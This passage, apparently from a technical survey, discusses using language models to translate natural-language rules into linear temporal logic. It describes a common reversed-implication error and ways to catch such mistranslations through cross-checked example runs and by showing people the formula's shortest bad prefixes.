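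*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that success falls as formulas get larger, nest more temporal operators and need larger automata, while the length of the English sentence is a less consistent predictor. Short rules about the order of two events should therefore be among the easier cases. This fits a small test by Kamath and colleagues, in which rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the retail tasks gave the same compliance and completion rates as handwritten ones.

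*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) also reports good results for most requirements, but some errors persisted across models. In one requirement, the models often reversed the direction of "if … then". For example, "Transfer money only with approval" is G(transfer → approved). The reversed formula, G(approved → transfer), permits unapproved transfers and requires a transfer at every approved step. Both formulas are well-formed safety properties that some traces satisfy and others violate, so automatic checks of these features would not reveal the error.

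Example runs can reveal a mistranslation. Anand and colleagues have one language model translate the manual into a formula while another writes short runs and labels them as compliant or not. A program reports every disagreement, and the models revise the formula or the label. The translation can still be wrong when they agree, because both models may misread the manual in the same way. People can do a similar check without knowing any logic if a tool shows them a few of the formula's shortest bad prefixes. The correct formula has a one-step bad prefix with an unapproved transfer, while the reversed formula has one with an approval and no transfer, which anyone who knows the rule would recognise as harmless.
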